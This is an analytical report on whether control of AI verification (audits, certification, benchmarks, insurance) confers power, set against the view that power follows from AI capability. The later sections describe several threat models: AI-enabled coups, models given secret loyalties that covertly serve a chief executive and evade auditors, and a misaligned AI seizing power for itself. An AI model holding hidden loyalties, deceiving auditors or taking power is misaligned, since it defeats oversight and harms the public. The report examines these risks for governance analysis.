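# Power through control of AI verification: the argument and its objections

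## What it means to verify AI, and what a verifier controls

Verifying a piece of AI work means establishing that it is what its maker says it is, to a standard that other people will act on. People who use AI routinely do this informally, by running the program or looking up the citation. Companies and governments do it more formally, with specialists who test a new model or inspect the firm that built it. The subject has drawn attention because AI systems produce code, reports and proofs much faster than people can check them. If that continues, anyone who can check such work and be believed may gain power over everyone who has to rely on it. No single text sets out the whole argument. Different authors hold different parts of it, and some reject it.

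Suppose a bank has handed most of its programming to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents propose thousands of software changes a week, such as correcting how the bank rounds interest or rewriting part of the fraud filter. The bank has to decide which changes to put into service, and a bad one could lose money or expose customers' accounts. If there are 5,000 changes a week and a careful reading takes half an hour, reading them all would take more than sixty people working full time. The bank will probably read some closely, run automatic tests on the rest, and accept much of the work on trust.

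### Outputs, systems and claims

The bank can check each change without knowing anything about the AI that wrote it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that someone who doesn't know how reliable an agent is can still run automated tests on its code and reject the code if it fails. The same is true of mathematical proofs written in a formal language, because a computer can check every step.

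Most outputs take more labour to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) breaks down the work of checking a scientific text. The checker has to find the central claims and the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and confirm that the evidence supports the claims. The author builds the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A reader can avoid that work only by trusting someone who has already done it, and a verifier's influence begins with that trust.

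Checking a whole system, such as a model before its release, is harder because testers can try only a sample of inputs and must judge from it how the model will handle the rest. Their results also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters its systems. For example, the bank's supplier might install a new version the day after the tests, which would then apply to a model the bank no longer uses.

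Some claims can't be verified by testing the model. A developer may state how much computing power it used in training, or that its staff followed its own safety policy. A state may declare that it is keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. To verify such claims, someone has to look at records, hardware and people, and consider what the other side may have left out. Brundage and colleagues call this last difficulty the completeness problem. They define "treaty-grade verification" as checks that hold up even if the other party deceives whenever it can, and they propose four assurance levels, which grade an audit by how much a sceptic must still take on trust. By their account, current practice in AI reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible.

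The bank has to consider the change, the model that wrote it, and the developer's statement that it tested the model for sabotage.

The terms used for checking AI systems overlap. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They use "verification" more narrowly than this report does, to mean confirming a specific claim, and call measuring a system's properties "evaluation". This report's sense covers both, provided that others will act on the result. In the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), certification means that an independent body attests that a product, service, organisation or person has been tested and has met objective standards. Assurance, which DSIT also defines there,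 is the broadest term and covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets criteria such as a regulation or a technical standard. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) notes that certification often follows an audit. An auditor might spend a month inside the company that sells the bank its model, and the bank might see only the certificate.

### What it takes to verify

Verification capacity consists of the access, expertise, tools (including computing power) and recognised standing that a verifier needs. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a British market of firms that check AI and reports shortages that affect all four.

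Access ranges from typing questions into a finished product to inspecting the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Most outside evaluators have access closer to the first kind, which limits what they can find out. A released model will usually refuse a dangerous request whether or not it is capable of fulfilling it, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it could help with a cyberattack needs a version with the refusals removed. Companies may withhold deeper access to protect commercially confidential information, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security.

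Expertise is hard to hire partly because it spans several fields. The UK government lists machine learning, law, governance and standards among the things an assurance team probably needs to know, and adds that the right combination is still unclear. The bank also needs reviewers with more than one kind of knowledge, because a reviewer who knows the programming language but not how the bank settles payments overnight will pass a change that breaks settlement.

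Even complete access does little for someone without the computers to use it. Some developers publish their models' weights, so in principle anybody can examine them. But Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that without public computing power "auditability collapses back to whoever owns the GPUs", the chips that run large models. Poor tools are a separate worry. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

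Finally, a verifier needs standing. An engineer at the bank may find a fatal flaw in a change, but if the release process does not require that engineer's signature, the finding is only an opinion. Lovén treats legitimacy, the social authority to call a judgment authoritative, as a scarce good separate from verified information. A government can confer some legitimacy by licence, but it also depends on the audience. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market with two AI providers in which certificates are always truthful but only some buyers can interpret them. Under certain conditions, both providers sell the low-quality product because too few customers reward a firm for earning a certificate, even though society would be better off if one of them sold the good product.

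A would-be verifier needs access, expertise and tools to produce reliable findings, and standing for those findings to have any effect. But standing can outlast the other three, so a body that no longer verifies anything keeps its influence until someone notices. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, often did no checks.

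### Why the buyer often cannot judge

The bank might hope to manage without verifiers by staying with a supplier that has served it well. This works for many products because buyers can judge their quality before paying, as with clothes, or after use, as with wine. But the buyer of what economists call a credence good may be unable to judge its quality even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973, and *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains it with car repairs. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic did the right repair, did a needlessly expensive one, or charged for work that was never done, which is why drivers have long been advised to ask for the replaced part.

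Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, separate two uses of the term "credence good". Some economists use it for cases like the driver's, where the buyer does not know what the car needs but notices whether it goes. Others use it for cases where buyers know exactly what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as when shoppers pay extra for tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. AI-written code looks more like the tuna, because the bank knows it wants code without security holes, but code with a hole runs just as smoothly until somebody finds the hole.

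Zhang and colleagues give similar examples, including a program that fails only in edge cases and legal or medical advice that is wrong but persuades a layperson. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) provides some experimental support. Its 1,263 participants did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm and could not verify the algorithm's quality. This was a single online task, and the bank's engineers would presumably do better with code. Even the amount of work delivered can be hard to confirm. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that companies selling access to language models have the opportunity and a significant financial incentive to exploit what their customers cannot see.

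Plenty of AI work is easy to verify. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first AI products to spread widely were ones whose results people could verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Verification gets harder as tasks get longer and as faults can stay hidden for longer.

The usual remedy for a credence good is a trusted intermediary who grades it. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026), a proposal whose author works at a company in this business, recommends one for AI but concedes that the grader's own work is also a credence good. Legal liability is another option, and it has experimental support. In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that requiring sellers to provide adequate quality had a crucial effect on how well the market worked, while requiring them to charge only for the quality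 they had provided had at best a minor effect.

This seems to suggest that the bank should worry less about inspecting its purchases and more about who pays when they fail, but someone still has to establish the failure. That is easy with a car that will not start, but if a loss might trace back to any of several thousand changes, the bank would need an investigator whom a court believes. Liability would then move much of the verifier's work from before the release to after the damage.

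### What a verifier can do with its position

A verifier's most obvious power is to refuse approval. If the bank's rules require a reviewer's approval before any change goes into service, the reviewer can stop any change. But the reviewer has this veto only if people follow the rule, and people under pressure break rules. MIT Sloan reports that when AI generates code faster than people can check it, the code often ships anyway.

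Delay can have much the same effect as refusal, and nobody has to justify a decision. The UK government cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average. Many firms opted out because of the cost. A wait that long would be serious for an AI model, because Brundage and colleagues count a model as "frontier" only while it is no more than a year behind the best. If approval took a year, a model that was at the cutting edge when submitted would spend most or all of its time at the frontier waiting.

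A verifier may also choose the criteria, which is probably its least visible power. The bank's reviewers might pass any change that clears the automatic tests, or they might require that a human be able to follow the code. Suppliers will build for whichever rule applies. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They find that lasting benchmarks define what counts as progress and steer later research. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of accepting those a company has picked. This would make audits more honest, and it would also give auditors more power.

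Nobody can examine everything, so the verifier also decides whom to examine closely. Sarantinos proposes slipping test questions with known answers into as little as 0.05% of an AI service's traffic, and testing more heavily only when something looks suspicious. This is sensible, but much then depends on what the verifier counts as suspicious. The bank's reviewers could spend months reading one supplier's code line by line and approve another's right away, and each decision would look reasonable.

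Finally, a verifier sees information that others may not. Brundage and colleagues list several kinds of access for auditors, including training records, board minutes, internal incident reports and staff interviews. The public might get a redacted summary while company executives, and sometimes regulators, read the full report. An auditor's knowledge of one developer could be very valuable to its rivals, so auditing schemes need confidentiality rules. How freely evaluators can use any of these powers depends partly on who pays them and on what terms developers give them access.

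A verifier does not need strong AI of its own. Raw capability, meaning what an actor's AI systems can do whether or not anyone else has checked them, is a different source of power. Rose Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* describes how automation could empower small groups that command large AI workforces, and could give one developer a huge lead over the rest. A developer with that lead might write better banking software than anyone else and still be unable to get the bank's reviewers to accept it, while a small auditing firm with no AI model might be able to delay its approval.

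Control over verification is also much narrower than control over what people believe in general. An interview with Hadshar by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes a scenario in which a handful of oligarchs shape the information environment and people's ideological commitments. A verifier determines only whether others will act on a particular output, system or claim. The bank's manager may think a change is fine and still be unable to install it.

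How much power this adds up to is in dispute, and there are four main positions.

- Power gathers where AI is verified, because work becomes cheap to produce while checking it stays scarce, as in the economic model that Catalini and colleagues propose, and those who can check and be believed control what everyone else may safely use.
- Power still follows from capability, because the actor with the best AI can do its own checking, or act without anybody's approval.
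- Many independent parties can share the work of checking, so that nobody has to trust a single verifier and no verifier gains much of a hold.
- Shared checking is too costly or too unreliable to depend on, because the checkers repeat one another's work or miss the same faults.

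## The case that power gathers where AI is verified

The argument that verifiers will gain power over everyone who relies on AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI makes work very cheap to produce.
2. Checking that work well stays scarce and expensive.
3. People cannot, or may not, act on important work that nobody has checked.
4. Checking rewards size, so a few large verifiers come to do most of it.
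5. Those few verifiers therefore decide which AI work everybody else can use.

Catalini and colleagues argue that production gets cheap, that checking stays scarce and that checking rewards size. One of them, Jane Wu, presented the contrast between cheap work and scarce trust at a California state senator's town hall, in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026). But Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use a lot of unchecked work unless somebody makes them pay when it fails, so they accept the third premise only on that condition. They do not draw the argument's conclusion. Esposito and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, but only for benchmarks.

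### Why checking falls behind

Catalini and colleagues treat the economy as a long list of tasks and give each task two costs. The cost to automate is what it costs to have an AI agent do the task. It falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow, and it is higher for tasks with more to measure. An agent takes over a task once this cost drops below a human's wage. The cost to verify is what it costs to check the result:

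*cost to verify = expert's pay × delay before results appear ÷ expert's experience*

Somebody will check the task only if this comes to less than the budget for checking it.

The delay can be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling, or years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count it as a cost because whoever approves the work stays answerable for a hidden error until it is found. At the bank, a mistake in the layout of customers' statements might show up the next day, while a flaw in the code that approves loans might go unnoticed until the loans go bad three years later. Taken literally, the formula makes the loan code about a thousand times as expensive to verify, even if both changes take an hour to read. That seems far too much, but a reviewer who had to answer for a change for three years would surely want more than an hour's pay.

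Experience can lower the cost of verification, because an expert can often see how a change will turn out without waiting for it to happen. But experts are also paid more, so the total cost depends on how fast pay rises with experience. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns 2.8 times as much, verification costs about 40% more. If that reviewer earns only 1.4 times as much, it costs about 30% less. Catalini and colleagues conclude that if pay rises faster than experience, the most advanced work would be the hardest to afford to check. They don't estimate how pay rises in practice.

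This is hard to reconcile with another of their results. They argue that automating junior work will mean that fewer people become experts, and that verification will get more expensive as experience declines. In the formula, the cost rises this way if pay stays fixed. But if pay rises faster than experience, the cheapest reviewer is a novice, and losing experts would make checking cheaper. One fix would be to assume that a review is worthless below a minimum level of skill, which is plausible for the bank's settlement code. Another would be to assume that pay rises as experts get rarer, which they mention but do not work out.

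Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do economically minus the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. Suppose the bank has 100 kinds of task (all the figures for the bank in this section are invented). Agents can do 40 of them economically, reviewers can afford to check 50, and 30 meet both conditions. The gap is then minus 10 percentage points, yet the bank has ten kinds of automated task that it can't afford to check. Now suppose better AI lets agents do 90 kinds economically, and reviewers can still afford to check 50, including 45 of those 90. The gap becomes 40 points, and the proportion of automated tasks that reviewers can afford to check falls from 75% to 50%. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger lies in the automated work that goes unchecked,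 and that the gap is only a rough guide to it.

Their central proposition is that more computing power pushes automation towards every task, while human experience continues to limit verification. The proof is short because computing power appears only in the formula for automation, not in the one for verification. They treat AI checkers separately and warn that these may share the faults of the AI they check. Verification is also scarce partly by definition. Once a check becomes routine enough to measure, such as an automatic test that code must pass, they reclassify it as production. Verification in their model therefore means whatever checking is still difficult, which will be scarce however much of the work machines take over. The argument about power, however, needs a claim about verification in the ordinary sense, which includes automatic tests.

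The evidence from outside the model is suggestive at best. Catalini and colleagues take pay, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they do not fit the model to data. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This supports their worry about where future experts will come from, but it is little help in estimating the current cost of checking. They also cite Google's DORA reports on software teams, in which greater use of AI is associated with less stable releases. We would expect this pattern if checking were falling behind, but teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways.

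In issue 447 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark enjoyed the ideas in Catalini and colleagues' paper but wondered whether its economic theory was "theory slop", included more for show than to support the argument. The acknowledgements do thank four AI models for their work on the manuscript, which the group still lists as a working paper. But the core algebra is simple enough to check by hand, and the assumptions deserve more suspicion than the proofs.

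### What the bank would pay for checked work

Suppose the bank's reviewers can check 200 changes a week. If the number of changes that agents propose each week rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the share checked falls from 20% to 2%. If the bank uses all the unchecked changes and 10% of them are faulty, the number of faulty changes going into service rises from 80 a week to 980. This assumes that the reviewers catch every fault in the changes they check.

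Now suppose that a fault costs $5,000 on average. Each unchecked change then carries an expected loss of $500, and the 9,800 unchecked changes together carry $4.9 million a week. An outside firm offers to check each change and pay for any fault it misses. Checking and payouts together cost the firm $100 a change, and the bank would pay up to $500. If only one firm can provide this service, it could make nearly $4 million a week from a single bank. If several can, they will bid the price down towards $100 and the bank will keep most of the benefit. So scarce checking makes a verifier rich only if rivals find it hard to offer the same service.

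The bank's willingness to pay also depends on who bears the damage. If customers bear nine-tenths of it, an unchecked change costs the bank only $50, and it won't pay $100 to have the change checked. Catalini and colleagues expect that wherever liability is weak, firms will run unchecked agents, keep the savings and leave most of the damage to others. Each firm's checking also produces tools and lessons that other firms can use, which gives every firm a reason to leave the checking to others. Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to limit AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to hold up under the competitive pressure to deploy it. On this account, the premise that people cannot act on unchecked work is true only where a law, an insurer or a contract requires checking.

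A law could do this in two ways. It could make the bank pay for all the damage, in which case the bank would pay up to $500 for checking and could go without if the price were higher. Or it could forbid unchecked changes. If an average change is worth $2,000 to the bank, not counting any damage, the bank would then pay almost $2,000 for checking rather than lose the change, so a sole verifier could charge almost four times as much for the same work.

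### Why a few firms might do most of it

Catalini and colleagues expect verification to merge with insurance. They argue that once AI does the work cheaply, customers will pay mainly for a promise that somebody will cover the loss if the work goes wrong. They predict that top experts may cluster in a few dominant "underwriters of record", firms rich enough to make that promise. High-assurance verification would then come from an oligopoly, and customers without access to it would have to use AI work that carries no such promise.

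The need for capital is one reason to expect power to gather where AI is verified. A firm that vouches for 9,800 changes a week must be able to pay if hundreds fail at once, which may well happen because many agents run on the same models. A firm with more money can also buy better tools, which reduce its losses and so make its borrowing and insurance cheaper.

A verifier also gains an advantage from its records, because each fault it investigates helps it recognise the next one. Catalini and colleagues therefore extend their formula so that a larger library of past cases lowers the cost of verification. For example, a payments company with years of disputed transactions can classify a new dispute faster than a start-up can. They think such data could create a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Talent has a similar effect, because a firm can record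 a top expert's corrections and reuse them across a large fleet of agents.

This part of the paper is much less developed than the model of costs. Catalini and colleagues present most of it as economic intuition and leave the full formal treatment of their extensions to a later version. They do not derive how many underwriters there would be or how much of the market each would hold.

The argument from capital looks the weakest, because one firm can check the work while another covers the loss. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, launched an insured voice agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tested the agent with simulated attacks and certified it, which gave outside insurers enough information to take on the risk. Catalini and colleagues cite the deal as a sign that their prediction is already coming true. But it is only one deal, and it suggests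 that a certifier does not need to be rich if insurers trust its findings. Catalini and colleagues also concede that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of the most advanced AI.

The argument from records is stronger, but it doesn't obviously lead to a few verifiers for the whole economy, because records of banking faults are of little use for checking drug trials. It might instead lead to a dominant verifier in each field, which would be just as uncomfortable for the bank. But the bank may own the best records itself. Catalini and colleagues think established firms in finance, healthcare and aviation will have an advantage because they hold decades of records of what went wrong. A large bank might do its own verification, and smaller banks might come to depend on it.

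### Who writes the tests

Before the bank reviews any changes, it has to choose a model, and it will probably look at benchmark scores. Esposito and Zhang argue that the useful part of a benchmark shrinks as models improve and gets more expensive to replace. Suppose two suppliers' models both correctly answer the same 90 of 100 questions. The bank's choice then depends on the other ten, and whoever wrote those ten has more influence over it than everyone who wrote the other 90 combined. If the next versions of both models answer all 100 correctly, the test can no longer separate them.

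In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question distinguishes best between AI models when its difficulty matches the ability of the leading ones. A question that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. A question also loses value if it leaks into training data, or if developers tune their models to that kind of question. Test makers therefore have to keep writing new questions that match the leading models' ability, and they may not have long to do it. According to Esposito and Zhang, models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction.

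Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write such questions, because the job takes deep knowledge of a field, judgement that nobody can fully reduce to rules, and a sense of how AI models fail. Ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot do the work of a hundred highly expert ones. This is a good reason to think harder questions cost more, but Esposito and Zhang also assume, without deriving it, that the cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty. They also place every question on a single scale of difficulty. Catalini and colleagues describe AI abilities as jagged, meaning a model may do well at one task and badly at another that looks no harder. If so, a cheap question that most people find easy might still separate two leading models.

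Esposito and Zhang's evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

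These figures suggest that difficult evaluation work pays better. Esposito and Zhang report no trend over time, so the figures do not show that this work is getting more expensive as models improve. The tasks also include AI training, and the analysis does not separate out writing benchmark questions. The workers also chose to join this platform, and people who could earn more there than in their main jobs had the most reason to join.

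The source of the pay analysis, an unpublished manuscript, is a further problem. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a related paper that Zhang also co-wrote, lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist and Ali Ansari as its chief executive. Because micro1 supplies expert evaluators, it has an obvious interest in the finding that they are scarce and valuable.

Even if good questions are scarce, writing them may not pay well. Anyone can use a public benchmark without paying for it, so Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to capture only part of its value and to invest too little. They describe benchmark makers' power as, at least initially, "epistemic". By choosing what to test, the makers influence what investors, regulators and the public believe about AI progress.

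Companies have a reason to shape the tests their models take. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company can put effort into raising the weight of questions that favour it. This effort is more worthwhile when more depends on the score and when the test's designers are easier to influence. A company can benefit from the choice of questions alone, without changing how answers are scored. Suppose a bank is choosing between two suppliers, one whose model is better at payments code and one whose model is better at detecting fraud. The first supplier wins if six of the ten deciding questions are about payments, and the second wins if six are about fraud. The bank might well accept either test as fair.

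This result is about the incentives of the companies that take the tests, and it does not establish that the people who write the tests have much power. A benchmark maker cannot stop the bank from buying a model with a low score. The bank could also write a private test from its own past failures, which might predict the model's performance there better than any public score. Benchmark makers have more power where a regulator requires a particular score, or where buyers cannot practically run their own tests.

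### From profit to power

A verifier could earn a fortune from the bank without having any power over it, as long as the bank could use another verifier. Catalini and colleagues give reasons to expect a concentrated market. The argument that this concentration gives a verifier power over others also requires that the verifier can refuse approval for its own reasons and that whoever it refuses has no other way to proceed.

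Suppose the bank faces a single verifier and a ban on unchecked changes. The verifier could charge nearly $2,000 a change. Or it could charge $500 and require something else of the bank, such as dropping a supplier or handing over its customers' records. The bank would be better off agreeing to any demand that cost it less than $1,500 a change, or $14.7 million a week. Without the ban, the bank would refuse any costly demand on top of the $500 fee, because using the changes unchecked would leave it as well off as paying the fee alone.

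The verifier also needs discretion. If it has to apply published criteria and the bank can appeal, it can't easily trade approval for favours. Liability for the faults it misses gives it good reason not to approve bad work, but a wrongful refusal costs it only the fee. A verifier with hundreds of customers could do without one bank's fees for a month, while the bank might not survive a month without changing its software.

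Some of Catalini and colleagues' proposals would help make the missing premise true. They want democracies to make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards, with border measures against uncertified AI services. Under such a rule, a developer that was refused a certificate could lose access to much of the world economy. They want this to make firms compete on safety. But they also call for public registries of failures and common audit formats, which would weaken any single verifier's power.

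Christian Catalini and colleagues warn that a few technology companies could gain the power to "steer and tax" the economy of AI agents, but the companies they have in mind would control payment systems. Their preferred remedy is open blockchain networks, a field in which Catalini has worked as a co-creator of the cryptocurrency project Diem.

Catalini comes closer to the conclusion in an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*. Asked whether policymakers will listen to evidence from machines, Catalini expects a contest in which AI supplies both good evidence and convincing fakes, and the side that invests more in verification infrastructure has "more leverage in any given moment". Either side could win or lose that advantage. Catalini also calls concentrated capability the default outcome and recommends open-source models to counter it, partly because outsiders can audit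 them.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) describes a "verification gate" between an expensive market for work that people can prove is human-made and a cheap market for AI output. But it attributes growing bargaining power to the owners of the infrastructure that produces and distributes AI work, rather than to the verifiers.

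## The case that power still follows from capability

The rival view is that whoever has the most capable AI will hold the power, and verifiers will have only as much influence as that actor allows them. Much of the case comes from Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. She wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* and, with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, the 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, about how a small group could use AI to seize power. Neither is a reply to the argument about verifiers, but if they are right about capability, a certificate may have little effect.

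### How capability turns into power

Anyone with a big project today needs many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Those people can resign, leak or refuse an order, which limits what their leaders can attempt. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit. An organisation could run as many copies of a capable AI worker as its computing power allowed, and the copies might do things that most people would refuse. Ordinary people would also lose leverage, because a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' labour.

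None of this would concentrate power if everybody had equally good AI. Hadshar thinks they won't, partly because the rich can buy more computing power and partly because companies already use some models they have not released. The gap could become very large if AI takes over AI research. Each generation of AI would then help build a better one, in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. The first developer to start this loop might pull far ahead. Rivals a few months behind could start their own, but by then the leader might have entrenched its position.

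Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson that describes itself as speculative, works out what such a lead could do to the world economy. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. The essay illustrates this with a simple equation:

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

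Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how much size speeds up growth. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. When k × t reaches 0.4, the first has grown to 10 and the second to about 1.7, so a lead of two to one has become six to one. If both had grown at the same steady rate, the lead would still be two to one.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to leave everyone else behind. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole world, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would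 be 73%.)

The objection that worries Davidson most is copying. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of an AI service they pay for, and they can take apart the chips and robots they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by putting their AI to work abroad, where the new machines would be built and copied. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI had replaced the employees who knew the secrets. That seems right about trade secrets, but customers could still learn from the product.

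A single company would find it harder still. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, the rest of the world has $400 trillion, and a rival will catch up in nine months. To get ahead in time, the company would have to double its stock every month. Davidson estimated that just after AI matches human abilities, the stock would double once a year, which would turn $1 trillion into about $1.7 trillion in nine months. Davidson later added that faster doubling looked more plausible, because AI may have improved well beyond human level by then, but still thinks the company is unlikely to get ahead.

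A small group that could take over a state might not need to outgrow anybody. Coups sometimes need very few people. According to 80,000 Hours, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The plotters' main task is to stop everyone else from coordinating against them, often by making the outcome look settled. With AI in the armed forces, they might need hardly any human help. A head of state could commission military systems that obey one person instead of the law, or an attacker could hack into military systems. A developer could also give its models a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally but covertly serve its chief executive. If those models helped train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

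### Why a certificate might not matter

An actor that can take what it wants does not need anybody's approval. The bank might give in to a sole verifier because it could not risk breaking a law against unverified changes. But a company with its own army, or with more money than the government that regulates it, could ignore the same law.

Verifiers may also have to depend on the developers they check, because the best tools for examining a very capable model are likely to be other very capable models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers an army that buys AI from a supplier far ahead of its rivals. Only the supplier's systems would be powerful enough to vet each other, and they would be unlikely to be impartial. The bank would have the same problem if it had to use its supplier's model to check the safety of the supplier's code.

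A developer can also limit what a verifier sees. A secret loyalty may leave traces in the training data, but an auditor who can only type questions into the finished product will never see them. 80,000 Hours thinks secret loyalties might be technically easy to find, since auditors could test a model in many situations and study its internal workings. But it expects they could still go undetected, because auditors may lack access or good enough AI.

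One possible remedy for the last two problems is 80,000 Hours' suggestion to give trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors access to the best AI, even when it is too dangerous to release widely. But somebody has to make the developer agree to this, so the remedy depends on the developer not yet being strong enough to refuse.

### Why a capable actor still needs checks

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI has to be sure that the AI will obey. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might be less willing to attempt a power grab if they feared that their AI was misaligned, meaning it did not reliably pursue the goals they gave it. A LessWrong comment about *AI-enabled coups* argues that such an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

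This makes verification valuable to the most capable actor, but it does not obviously make verifiers powerful. The ruler needs to know whether the army is loyal, but does not need to prove it to anyone else. An in-house team could do the checking, and the ruler could dismiss that team. The team would have some power over the ruler if nobody else could tell whether the army would obey. But people who plot coups tend to take risks, and some would go ahead without checking.

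A better reply is that a developer will still need other people for a long time. It has to sell to customers, borrow money and win government contracts. Secret loyalties in its AI systems are no use for a coup until a defence ministry installs those systems, and the ministry can inspect them first. Even the company in Davidson's essay would have to fight off antitrust cases and a government with strong security reasons to intervene. Governments can still restrain leading developers, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

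Hadshar's own recommendations fit this reply. They include audits for secret loyalties and safety checks on AI that governments buy, which would be pointless if power always followed from capability. The two views may be right about different periods. While a developer's lead is modest, it needs approval that a verifier can withhold, but once the lead is large enough, it no longer needs approval. None of these authors estimates how large that lead would have to be. The first period may matter more than its length suggests, because verifiers could still use it to prevent the second.

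The second argument, that only a capable model can check a capable model, also has exceptions. Plenty of work is much easier to check than to do, and a weak checker can catch a strong model's mistakes in that work.

### Verifier's law

A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts this with two other cases. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as working it out, and anyone can propose a new diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, since each check takes almost no effort once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program.

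Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anyone who can score attempts automatically can set up such training. It works best when a task has five properties:

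- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions, instead of just passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by a sophisticated form of guess-and-check. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons. A computer can measure any proposed hexagon almost instantly, so the system can try a huge number of them and build on the best. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

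The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei notes that most benchmarks proposed so far are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Wei calls the relationship between verifiability and ease of training proportional but doesn't measure it. It is easier to believe only that more verifiable tasks are easier to train AI on, because reinforcement learning needs some kind of score.

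If the law is roughly right, good checks are a source of capability. Suppose the bank turns its records of every payment failure of the past twenty years into 50,000 automatic tests, which it can use to screen the changes its agents propose. A developer could use the same tests to train a model that writes better payments code than any rival's. If the bank sold the tests to only one developer, it would influence who has the best AI as well as which AI it accepts. Wei writes about which tasks AI will master and does not discuss who would gain from owning the checks.

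The bank's advantage might not last. Its tests become less informative about a model once the model has trained on them, so the developer has little reason to pay for them again. Developers can also write many checks themselves, particularly in mathematics and programming. Even a good audit is useless as a training signal if it takes three months. The checks that do the most to build capability are therefore quick, automatic and easy to copy, unlike those most likely to give a verifier lasting power over others, which are slow and depend on the verifier's standing.

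Capability helps produce checks too. A developer with a better model can use it to write harder tests, train the next model on them, and repeat. This is probably the best reason to think that a developer will end up with both kinds of power.

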